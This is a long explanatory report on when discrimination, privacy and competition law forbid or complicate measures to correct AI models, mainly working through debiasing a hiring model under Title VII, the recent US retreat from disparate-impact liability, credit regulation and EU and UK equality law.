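# When existing law forbids the measures that would make AI behave as intended

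## What does it mean to say that the law forbids a safety measure?

Companies that build AI systems take safety measures, meaning steps to make those systems behave as intended. They correct models that treat groups of people unequally, scan conversations for signs of danger, test models for harmful abilities, train them to refuse some requests, and occasionally coordinate with rivals. Some of these measures may conflict with laws on discrimination, privacy, speech, criminal content and competition, most of which legislators wrote with human decision-makers and ordinary firms in mind. Sometimes the law does prohibit the measure, sometimes nobody knows whether it does, and sometimes the developer can avoid the prohibition by designing the measure differently.

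Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applications from 0 to 100 and interviews everyone who scores 70 or above. The employer finds that a much smaller share of women than of men gets an interview. The simplest correction, which takes one line of code, is to keep the pass mark at 70 for men and lower it for women until the two shares match. This is very probably illegal in the United States. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination, and its subsection (l), as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using "different cutoff scores", on the basis of sex.

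Leaving the model alone carries a risk too. American law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, sex or another protected trait, and the lower pass mark for women does that to men. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than another without adequate justification, and the single pass mark of 70 may do that to women. The second idea comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where an employer required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. According to FindLaw's summary, these requirements disproportionately shut out Black workers and were unrelated to job performance, and the Court found them discriminatory without proof that the company meant any harm.

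A disparate-impact case now has three steps, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The worker first shows the disparity, usually with statistics. The employer must then prove that the practice that caused it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met its legitimate needs without the disparate impact.

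So the employer in the example faces opposing duties, because one rule penalises a measure and another rule in the same statute penalises its absence. The legal blog post *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* quotes Justice Antonin Scalia, who anticipated a version of this conflict in 2009 when he wrote of a "war between disparate impact and equal protection".

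### Where developers can intervene

Moving a pass mark is only one way to change what a model does, and it comes late in the process. Up to three parties may be in a position to act. The developer builds the model, the provider offers it to users, and the deployer builds it into its own product; one company may be all three. Between them they can step in at these points:

- The training data, meaning the examples from which the model learns. A developer can add, remove or reweight them, for instance by including more records of women who did the job well. Copyright and privacy law already apply here, as Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, point out.
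- The training objective, which is the quantity that training pushes the model to increase or reduce. A developer can add a penalty for making more mistakes about women than about men, or a reward for declining to explain how to build a bomb.
- The decision threshold, the score at which a number turns into a yes or a no. This is the 70 in the hiring example.
- The output filter, usually a separate program that checks the model's answer and blocks it if it falls into a prohibited category. Input filters do the same to users' requests before the model receives them.
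- Monitoring, in which software or employees review what passes between users and the model once the product is in use.
- Testing, which covers both measuring a model's errors and deliberately trying to make it do something harmful.
- The release decision: whether to put the model out, when, and to whom.

Different measures can produce the same result. An employer could get equal pass rates for men and women by changing the training data, the objective or the threshold, and an outsider who sees only who got an interview might not be able to tell which. The law may still treat the three differently. A separate threshold for each sex makes the result of an identifiable applicant depend on their sex, whereas a change to the training data is made before anyone has applied.

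### Rules written for people

Many of the relevant rules depend on facts about human beings, and motive is the clearest case. Under subsection (m) of Title VII, a worker establishes a violation by showing that sex was "a motivating factor" in an employment practice. A court has to infer a human recruiter's motive from remarks and patterns of hiring. A model has no motive in the ordinary sense, but its behaviour is unusually easy to examine. Anyone with access can change the sex on an application, run it again and compare the two scores. Its developers also set that behaviour in advance, through choices they can measure and usually write down.

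Judged by motive, a repair can therefore look worse than the defect it corrects. Suppose a model passes few women because of an accident in its training data, and nothing in the records shows that anyone wanted to keep women out. If a developer then repairs the model with a correction keyed to sex, a dated file shows that somebody took sex into account.

*Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) cites Talia Gillis and Jann Spiess's argument that discrimination doctrine is poorly prepared for algorithms because the typical case focuses on the human part of a decision. Kolt and colleagues likewise warn that concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. American policy has meanwhile come to focus even more on motive. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, argued that disparate impact should serve only as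 a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination" (quoted in Religion Clause, *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). Under that approach, a challenge to a hiring model would often involve searching for an intention that nobody had.

Other areas of law also depend on human acts. A privacy statute may apply only if somebody "reads" or intercepts a message, and it is unclear whether anybody has read a message that a program scored and discarded in under a second. Criminal statutes punish people who "possess" certain images, and a tester who checks whether a model will generate such an image may end up possessing one if it does. Competition law restricts an "agreement" between rivals, a word that describes a signed contract better than it describes two laboratories publishing similar safety policies after reading each other's.

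In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the 1964 Act's central test for a screening device, whether it measures what the job requires, works for a machine as it did for a paper exam. That seems right for disparate impact, where cases depend on effects and job relevance, not on anyone's state of mind. It is less convincing where cases depend on motive. Boeglin also doubts that the mismatch between existing law and AI is as common as critics suppose. His example is rules against conflicts of interest, which keep their purpose because a developer may well want to enrich itself even if its model does not. Much the same is true of a hiring model, since a person chose its objective and threshold.

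### A different question: should AI systems obey the law?

A growing literature on law and AI alignment has a subject that sounds almost identical to this one. Kolt and colleagues use "legal alignment" to mean designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes placing legal duties directly on AI agents. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes a more modest variant, which it calls the Fictive Approach, that would count an AI agent's action as a violation whenever a human would have broken the law by doing the same thing.

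All of these proposals concern the conduct of the AI system, whereas a conflict between law and a safety measure concerns the conduct of the people shaping it. A model that never generates illegal images behaves lawfully, but the test that would confirm this might be a crime. Boeglin contrasts law as an umpire, who calls a foul when a system is badly aligned, with law as a coach, who supplies examples of good behaviour. In these conflicts, the foul is the developer's method of aligning the system. Boeglin argues for legal alignment partly on the grounds that training a model on legal norms improves its behaviour and lowers the developer's liability through the same work. The developer loses that combined benefit when the training itself creates the liability.

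### Four possible answers

"The law forbids it" can mean several things, and the hiring example can supply a case of each.

- Forbidden outright: every workable form of the measure breaks a law. Separate pass marks for men and women on an employment test belong here. A smaller difference between the marks, or better software to apply it, would not help.
- Lawful in some forms: the law bars some designs of the measure and permits others that serve the same end. Narrowing the gap in pass rates is like this. The employer may not do it with separate pass marks. It can drop a factor that screens out women and has no bearing on the job, and the last step of a disparate-impact case gives it a reason to.
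- Legally unclear: no court or regulator has settled the question, and the risk itself deters developers. Suppose the developer uses applicants' sex during training to even out the model's errors, then withholds it when the model scores real people. Subsection (l) covers altering the results of a test, and its wording leaves room to argue over whether a choice made in training does that. A coordinated pause, in which developers agree to stop or delay building or releasing models under stated conditions, raises similar doubts in competition law.
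- Not forbidden: people say that the law blocks the measure, but it does not apply. A cautious manager might believe that Title VII prevents the company from even counting how many men and women pass. Counting adjusts no score and changes no result.

Whether the law forbids a safety measure depends largely on how broadly one describes it. A team might describe the same proposal as "lower the pass mark for women" or "stop the model from screening out qualified women." The law prohibits the first but leaves several ways to achieve the second. People who say that the law forbids debiasing usually have the narrower description in mind.

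Companies also have their own reasons for choosing one description over another. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that firms can use techniques they present as protecting privacy or reducing bias, such as encryption and synthetic data, to keep their data operations out of reach of regulation. Their paper is about firms using safety to argue against legal oversight, but a firm could just as easily use the law to argue against safety work it would rather not pay for. A claim that the law forbids a safety measure therefore deserves checking against the text of the statute.

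### The order of questions

Checking it means working through five questions, and the order matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Does the law apply at all? Subsection (l) covers the selection and referral of people for jobs and promotions. A bank that scores loan applications has other statutes to worry about, but not this one.
2. Does the measure meet each element of the violation? Elements are the separate facts that an accuser has to establish. For subsection (l) there must be an employment-related test, someone must have adjusted its scores, set different cutoffs or otherwise altered its results, and they must have done so on the basis of a listed trait. If one of these is missing, there is no violation of that subsection.
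3. Does an exception cover it?
4. Would another design avoid the problem while serving the same end?
5. Who can sue?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, this law does not forbid the measure. If the law applies and all its elements are met, a yes to the third or fourth question generally means that the measure is lawful in some forms, and a no to both means that the law forbids it outright. A measure is legally unclear when one of the questions has no clear answer, most often the second.

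Exceptions differ in how much protection they give. A safe harbour is a rule under which conduct that meets set conditions is not a violation. Under the one in the US health-privacy rule, a hospital may treat records as de-identified if it strips out eighteen listed kinds of identifier and does not know that the remaining information could still identify someone. A company can check such a list before it acts. An affirmative defence protects a defendant only if the defendant proves it in court. Business necessity works this way in a disparate-impact case, so an employer that acted lawfully may still spend years and a great deal of money proving it. For a developer deciding whether to try something new, the type of exception can matter more than the substance of the rule.

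### Promises not to enforce

The question of who can sue causes the most confusion, because it is easy to mistake a regulator's promise not to enforce a law for protection from that law. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close, with limited exceptions, every pending charge that rested solely on unintentional discrimination (disparate impact), according to an internal memo described in Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The same memo told staff to send the affected workers "right to sue" letters, which give a worker 90 days to file in federal court. Employers could therefore still be sued over the charges the agency had dropped. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes *Cross v. EEOC*, in which a former Amazon delivery driver sued the agency for closing her charge that strict delivery quotas effectively denied drivers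 bathroom breaks.

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion went beyond a change in priorities and declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. It reasoned that the guidelines exposed employers to liability regardless of likely intent, and so pressured them to discriminate by race. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. Private claims and state-law claims remain available, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 a proposal to rescind the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines had reached the White House for review. Rescission would remove the agency's advice to employers but would not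 change Title VII.

This changes the risks for the employer with the hiring model but removes neither duty. If the employer leaves the gap alone, the EEOC will probably not pursue a case, but a rejected woman still can, and in many states she also has a state-law claim. If it lowers the pass mark for women, both the EEOC and the rejected men could take action against it. A later administration could also reverse the EEOC's position with another memo.

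A milder example comes from Europe, where the European Commission has said that it will focus enforcement of the EU's AI Act on whether the companies that signed its voluntary code of practice keep to it, and that signatories can count on "increased trust", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. This describes how the Commission intends to behave, but it does not change what the Act requires or bind anyone suing under another law. Such a promise gives a developer a good deal of protection while it lasts if only the regulator can bring a case, but much less if any user or job applicant can sue for damages.

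## Does discrimination law forbid correcting a model by race or sex?

Setting a separate pass mark for each group is the crudest way to even out a hiring model's results. Applying it and the subtler methods to the same set of numbers makes them easier to compare.

Suppose 300 people apply for a job, 200 from group A and 100 from group B. A model scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70. This cutoff passes 100 A applicants (50%) and 30 B applicants (30%), so group B's rate is 0.6 times group A's. Under the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact, but an employer that meets the guideline can still lose in court. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that the EEOC has called the guideline a "general rule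 of thumb".

Judges also consider whether chance could explain the gap. Here it probably could not, because a difference of 20 percentage points between groups of this size is about 3.3 standard deviations, and courts tend to take notice at two or three. A rejected applicant from group B would therefore get past the first step of a disparate-impact case fairly easily. If the employer would rather fix the model than defend it, it can lower the cut-off for group B, remove a feature that predicts poorly, use group data during training, or choose the least unequal of several equally accurate models.

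### A lower cut-off for group B

The employer keeps the model and adds a second threshold, say 66, at which 40 B applicants pass. The ratio rises to exactly 0.8. The remaining ten-point gap is about 1.6 standard deviations, which chance could plausibly explain.

The loss of accuracy is small. If the employer passes an applicant it would otherwise have rejected, and that applicant has a chance *p* of doing the job well, the expected number of correct decisions changes by 2*p* − 1. Suppose a score of 70 corresponds to an even chance in both groups, and each of the ten extra B applicants has a 45% chance. The employer then expects one more mistake in 300 decisions. If it has only 130 interview places, it must also raise the cut-off for group A. It could pass 92 applicants from A and 38 from B, and eight A applicants would then lose an interview.

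*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) proves that for any chosen degree of equality between groups' pass rates, setting a separate threshold for each group gives the highest accuracy. Once an employer has decided how many people to pass from each group, it does best by passing the most promising people in each, which is what separate thresholds do. Any other rule that passes the same numbers replaces someone more promising with someone less promising. The proof assumes that the employer knows each person's true chance of success, which in practice it can only estimate.

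Section 703(l) of Title VII specifically prohibits the most accurate correction. Congress added the section in 1991 to end "race norming". State employment offices had been reporting scores on a federal aptitude test as percentiles within each racial group, so a Black applicant's result showed their rank among Black applicants only. *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter in a National Academies study of the test, describes how the Labor and Justice departments disagreed about whether this was legal. Congress settled the dispute with a one-sentence ban that has no exception for business necessity, good motives or small adjustments.

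The subsection does not define "employment related test", but a score that decides who gets an interview fits the ordinary meaning of the words. A developer might argue that a model's ranking of applicants is not such a test, though it would be unwise to build a product on that assumption.

Voluntary affirmative action does not make the lower cut-off lawful. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court let employers favour under-represented groups under limited plans to correct a marked imbalance. Neither case involved altered test scores, and both came before section 703(l), which forbids the lower cut-off outright. The two decisions still stand, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out, but the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on such plans in June 2026. According to Venable's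 *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

### Dropping a feature that predicts poorly

A model's features are the facts it uses about each applicant. Suppose this model deducts points for gaps in employment, which are common in group B but are a poor predictor of job performance. The developer retrains the model without that feature and compares the two versions on past employees whose performance it knows. Accuracy stays the same if the feature carried no information and falls slightly if it carried a little.

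The ratio may not improve, because the other features may contain the same information in another form. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie found that withholding race itself from sentencing algorithms does not prevent unequal recommendations, and can make them more unequal, because race correlates so strongly with other factors.

This is legally the safest correction, since *Griggs* required Duke Power to remove an unjustified barrier. The difficulty under *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is timing. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates qualified at roughly twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters sued and won, five votes to four. The majority held that discarding the results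 because of their racial pattern was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Beyond the statistics, the city needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job, or that the city had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

The majority reasoned that because section 703(l) bars an employer from rescoring a test by race, the employer also may not discard the test to get a better racial distribution. But it added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design one that offers everybody a fair opportunity.

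Under this distinction, an employer may drop the deduction for employment gaps before anybody applies. Its position looks more like New Haven's if it scores 300 people, sees the ratio of 0.6, retrains the model and issues a new list of interviews. It would at least have better evidence than the city did, because its own comparison shows that employment gaps are only weakly related to job performance.

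Many hiring models fit neither description. An employer may use one all year and update it every month, using each batch of applicants as data for the next version. *Ricci* does not settle that case. The legal scholar Martha Minow, quoted in *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, warns that testing an algorithm on applicants and then modifying it could put an employer at similar legal risk. She is extrapolating from *Ricci*, and the risk seems much lower when the update affects only future applicants, since nobody loses a result they have already earned.

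### Using group data only in training

Training normally adjusts a model to make its average error as small as possible. For this correction, the developer adds a penalty and minimises

error + λ × |pass rate of A − pass rate of B|

instead. In the example, the difference between the pass rates starts at 0.2. If λ is zero, nothing changes. As λ grows, training sacrifices more accuracy to shrink the gap. The developer needs to know the group of each person in the training data, which raises privacy problems of its own, but the finished model never receives that information. Two applicants with identical files get identical scores.

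Lipton and colleagues wrote their paper to criticise this family of methods, which they call "disparate learning processes". They first tested a popular one on 2,000 simulated job applicants. The women averaged 5 years of experience and the men 11, and past employers had hired on experience alone. The data also included hair length, which was irrelevant to the work. The resulting model did not take sex as an input, but it nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring applicants with long hair. As a result, it rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years' experience and accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

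They then used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining features predicted sex only slightly better than guessing. Even so, the correction changed 43 applicants from accepted to rejected, including five women whose files resembled men's. It could raise women's admission rate from 71.4% of men's to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% at the same accuracy, and came close to full equality while losing less than one further percentage point of accuracy.

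Results on five public datasets varied. On a bank-marketing dataset, the hidden-group method reached parity. On income data, it left women slightly worse off than no correction, with a ratio of 29% compared with 31% uncorrected, while separate thresholds achieved 53% at the same accuracy. These figures are for one technique from 2017 and are little evidence about newer ones. The proof does cover newer techniques, and it shows that a model that cannot see the group can at best match separate thresholds at the same pass rates. In the hiring example, the employer might get its 40 B applicants, but probably not the best 40.

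*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds an objection about incentives. In graduate admissions, a method like this favours applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and penalises those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. The correction therefore puts a woman who wants to enter a male-dominated field at a disadvantage.

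The findings also weaken the legal case for hiding group membership from the model. If the other features reveal membership completely, the model can learn to infer it and in effect apply a different cut-off to each group. Lipton and colleagues argue that such a model should be no less suspect than one that uses group membership openly. If the features reveal membership only partly, the short-haired woman loses a job because of a correction meant to help women. Title VII protects "any individual", so equal totals for men and women would not obviously answer her complaint.

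### Does designing with race in mind count as discrimination?

No court has decided whether training of this kind violates Title VII. The most important phrase in section 703(l) is "otherwise alter the results", which could cover any step that changes who passes because of group membership, or only steps that change a result after the test has produced it.

Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), defends most group-aware debiasing, meaning the use of data on protected traits to reduce a model's unequal errors or outcomes. She argues that the first question is whether debiasing discriminates against anyone, not whether affirmative action doctrine can excuse it, which is where many scholars start. Building a model involves dozens of judgement calls about data, features and what counts as success, and no applicant is entitled to the version that one set of choices would have produced.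 On this view, a rejected applicant who would have passed under an earlier draft of the model has not been treated differently because of race.

Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that discrimination law does not bar every use of a protected trait. If a feature predicts well for one group and badly for another, a model may need group membership as an input to determine which information to rely on, and she argues that the law permits this in some contexts. Her argument is about discrimination law in general, and it would be harder to sustain for an employment test under section 703(l), because the model would be using an applicant's own group to produce their score.

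*Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* collects three arguments on the other side. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang described *Ricci* as a "sharp turn" that puts race-conscious corrections at "serious legal risk". Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst pointed out that an employer cannot correct a bias it has detected without considering who belongs to the protected group. Jan-Laurin Müller expected courts to treat even corrections made before or during training as largely illegal if the Supreme Court decided *SFFA v. Harvard* the way observers predicted.

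The Court did rule that way in June 2023, when it held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina could not give applicants an advantage for their race. It reasoned that admissions are zero-sum, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. The case concerned the Constitution and Title VI, the civil rights law for recipients of federal money. It did not involve Title VII, private employers or algorithms. Applying the ruling to a training penalty is again an extrapolation, though its zero-sum reasoning extends easily to an employer with 130 interview places.

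The ruling with the most similar facts, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), favours Kim. The designers of a police exam had looked at the results by race and then scored only nine of its 25 sections, a combination that narrowed the gap between racial groups' scores and still predicted job performance. White applicants sued, and a federal appeals court in New York ruled against them. It reasoned that everybody had faced the same test and the same scoring, and that wanting to reduce harm to Black candidates is not the same as wanting to harm others. *Ricci* later reversed a different decision of the same court without expressly overruling *Hayden*, and it is unclear how much of *Hayden* is still good law.

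Kim's argument seems strongest when the developer makes its choices before anyone applies and then scores everyone the same way. It gets weaker the more precisely the developer aims for a particular ratio. If the developer raises λ until the ratio reaches 0.80 and then stops, its records will look like those of a quota. The law on using group data in training is therefore unclear, and how the developer carries it out probably matters as much as the method itself.

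### Choosing the least unequal of several good models

Developers usually train more than one model. Changing the random starting point, the features or the settings produces many versions that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a developer trains fifty, finds twenty that are equally accurate, and picks the one with the highest ratio of the lower group's pass rate to the higher group's. This choice does not reduce measured accuracy.

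Part of the fairness gain may be due to chance. With only 100 applicants in group B, chance can easily move the measured ratio by 0.1 in either direction, so the model that scores best out of twenty on one set of applicants will usually score worse on the next. The developer should check its choice on people whose data it did not use in making that choice.

Emily Black and colleagues argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that the law should require companies to search for equally good models with smaller disparities. If such models almost always exist, a company that never looked for one has a weak claim that its disparity was necessary. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas find that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm works, because a model that looks better on existing data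 may not be better on new applicants. They recommend a standard of reasonable effort instead. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on the search, but consider them weak enough that companies can still search usefully.

Under existing law, the worker must identify such an alternative. National Women's Law Center (2026) describes it as a practice that would meet the employer's needs without the same unjustified harm. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) requires one that is "equally effective", and inserts those words in square brackets when it quotes the statute. The difference matters for models because a version that is half a percentage point less accurate might meet the employer's needs but would not be equally effective.

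In the same opinion, the office makes the strongest official attack on choosing a model this way. It says that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter racial balance, and that the victims are members of the group that the change has "balanced down". It relies on a 2026 voting-rights decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, and on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent when the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. A dissent is not law, and the appeals court ruling in the school's favour stood. *Callais* is about decisions by government actors, but the office extends it to decisions made at a government's behest. That extension fits an employer acting under pressure from the EEOC better than one that simply wants a fairer model.

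The opinion also creates a conflict. It accepts that an employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, but an employer that adopts the alternative to reduce that impact has acted to change the balance between groups. The office might answer that refusing such an alternative is evidence of discriminatory intent. That would explain the liability, but not how a developer could adopt the alternative without taking race into account.

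A developer that has measured how differently its model treats two groups will find it harder to plead ignorance. In 2015 Amazon discovered that a résumé-screening algorithm it had built but not used was penalising women. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* observes that if Amazon had used the algorithm, it could hardly have argued that no alternative existed once someone at the company knew about the bias, because it could have adjusted the algorithm.

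For now, choosing among equally accurate models is lawful in some forms. *Ricci* permits designing a selection process fairly in advance, *Hayden* supports the method, and the contrary opinion does not bind courts. A developer would have a stronger legal position if it wrote its selection rule before seeing any applicants and justified the rule by accuracy and relevance to the job as well as the group totals.

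### The retreat from disparate impact

The federal government once demanded a similar correction. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta over a system that disproportionately showed Black Facebook users ads for housing in majority-Black areas, and white users ads for housing in majority-white areas. Meta settled by agreeing to build a second algorithm that rebalanced who saw the housing ads, according to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*.

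Policy changed direction with Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded the parts of its Title VI regulations that covered unintentional disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel then reinterpreted the whole legal test for disparate impact in employment in its June 2026 opinion. Under its reading, employers' tests are presumed to be job-related, an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful, and the worker must prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the disparity. The deduction for employment gaps would probably survive on that reading, since an employer can offer a plausible reason for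 it.

OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, followed in July 2026 by removing references to the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC is moving more slowly. According to National Law Review, it projected final action to rescind the guidelines in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and expects no effect on how other agencies apply them. The Labor Department's regulations contain a copy of the guidelines, reproduced in the eCFR (the government's online code of regulations), that treats a selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it.

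The retreat has also made employers nervous about measurement. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) describes how the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. Measuring is lawful, but once an employer finds 0.6, its records will show either that it considered race in responding or that it knew of the disparity and did nothing.

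Credit law has changed more than employment law, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has rewritten a binding regulation. If the 300 people in the example were applying for loans, section 703(l) would not apply, but Regulation B would still forbid a lower cut-off for group B. That regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and has long barred lenders from considering race or sex when evaluating creditworthiness. Until this year it also recognised an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* dates that provision to 1977. The CFPB removed it in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

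Lenders can still be liable for disparate treatment, which includes using neutral criteria as proxies for a protected trait, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender that withholds an applicant's group from its model at decision time could therefore still be liable if the model rewards something like hair length, which is a proxy for sex. The CFPB's rule also restricts the use of race or sex to target customers in special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design products for disadvantaged groups, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

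On paper, a lender with a ratio of 0.6 now takes less risk under this statute by leaving its model uncorrected than by correcting it with group data. Courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Mortgage lenders must also consider the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015.

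### Lawsuits from both directions

Private suits against corrections have become easier to bring. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, accused the Ohio Department of Youth Services of denying her a promotion and then demoting her in favour of gay colleagues. Because she belonged to a majority group, lower courts had required extra evidence that her employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. The case did not involve a test or a model, but it means an A applicant can challenge a correction on the same terms as a B applicant can challenge the original gap. If the correction used separate cut-offs, an A applicant who failed with a score of 68 could simply point to a B applicant who passed with the same score. The other corrections produce no such pair, though the developer's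 emails might show why it chose the model.

Discrimination law can also give vendors a reason to correct their models, as in *Mobley v. Workday*. *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* (Solomon and Frerick, 2025) reports that Derek Mobley, a Black man in his fifties with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and often received a rejection within hours. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his case to proceed on the theory that Workday's software acted as its customers' agent, which would make Workday an "employer" under Title VII. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of other applicants over forty.

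In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The allegations include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). At a hearing, the judge called it "odd" for a California company to argue that California's civil rights laws did not apply (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*). No court has yet found that the software discriminated.

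For developers, the agency ruling may matter more than the eventual verdict, because a company selling a hiring model cannot assume that only its customers will be held responsible for the model's disparities. The state-law claims also do not depend on the Justice Department's view of Title VII. The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, urges states in *Disparate Impact in AI Accountability* to write disparate impact into their own statutes, and urges companies to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Legislators had already been moving in that direction. Of the 75 bills on AI discrimination that *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveyed, about 82% regulated what systems produce, usually through testing or audits.

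Winning such a case will still be hard. Solomon and Frerick point out that claimants must show that the AI caused their harm, often before they can access a system that its vendor treats as a trade secret. Winning will be even harder if courts adopt the causation standard in the June opinion.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law restricts separate cut-offs about as strictly as US law does, but it gives employers a more stable legal reason to use the other corrections. The EU's Court of Justice treats positive action, meaning measures that favour an under-represented group, as a limited exception to equal treatment. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected an automatic preference for women over equally qualified men, and in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a preference that left room for each man's individual circumstances. *Abrahamsson* (2000) ruled out appointing a less qualified candidate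 over a better qualified one, which is roughly what a lower cut-off does. In Britain, section 159 of the Equality Act 2010 lets an employer prefer an under-represented candidate who is as qualified as the rival, but not as a standing policy. Cheshire Police relied on this section when it treated 127 candidates as equally qualified because they had all passed an interview, and in 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against a white heterosexual man. It remains unsettled whether a training penalty counts as positive action. EU and British legislation both still prohibit indirect discrimination, their equivalent of disparate impact. An employer in either place with a ratio of 0.6 can therefore drop the weak feature or choose the fairer model and give compliance with that prohibition as its reason.

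## May developers collect the sensitive data that bias testing needs?

An employer cannot calculate a ratio of 0.6 between two groups' pass rates without knowing which applicants belong to which group. Detecting unequal error rates requires the same information. Suppose a bank has 10,000 honest credit-card customers, of whom 2,000 belong to a racial minority, and its fraud model wrongly blocks 100 of them. The bank learns of each mistake when the customer complains. If 20 of the 100 belong to the minority, the model is wrong about 1% of people in both groups. If 50 do, it is wrong about 2.5% of the minority and about 0.6% of everyone else. A bank that does not know its customers' race cannot tell which of these is happening, because it sees 100 mistakes in both cases.

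### Asking borrowers in the United States

For most consumer loans, Regulation B bars American lenders from asking applicants about their sex, race, colour, religion or national origin, with a few exceptions listed in the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. The ban makes it harder for a loan officer to hold an applicant's race against them, but it offers less protection against a model, which can infer race from other facts in the file.

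The rule is reversed for mortgages. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires lenders to ask anyone borrowing to buy or refinance their main home about their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. Applicants may decline, but the lender must then record their ethnicity, race and sex as best it can from their appearance or surname. From 1 January 2028, small-business lenders will have to collect similar data about the owners of firms that apply, under a revised CFPB rule that took effect on 30 June 2026.

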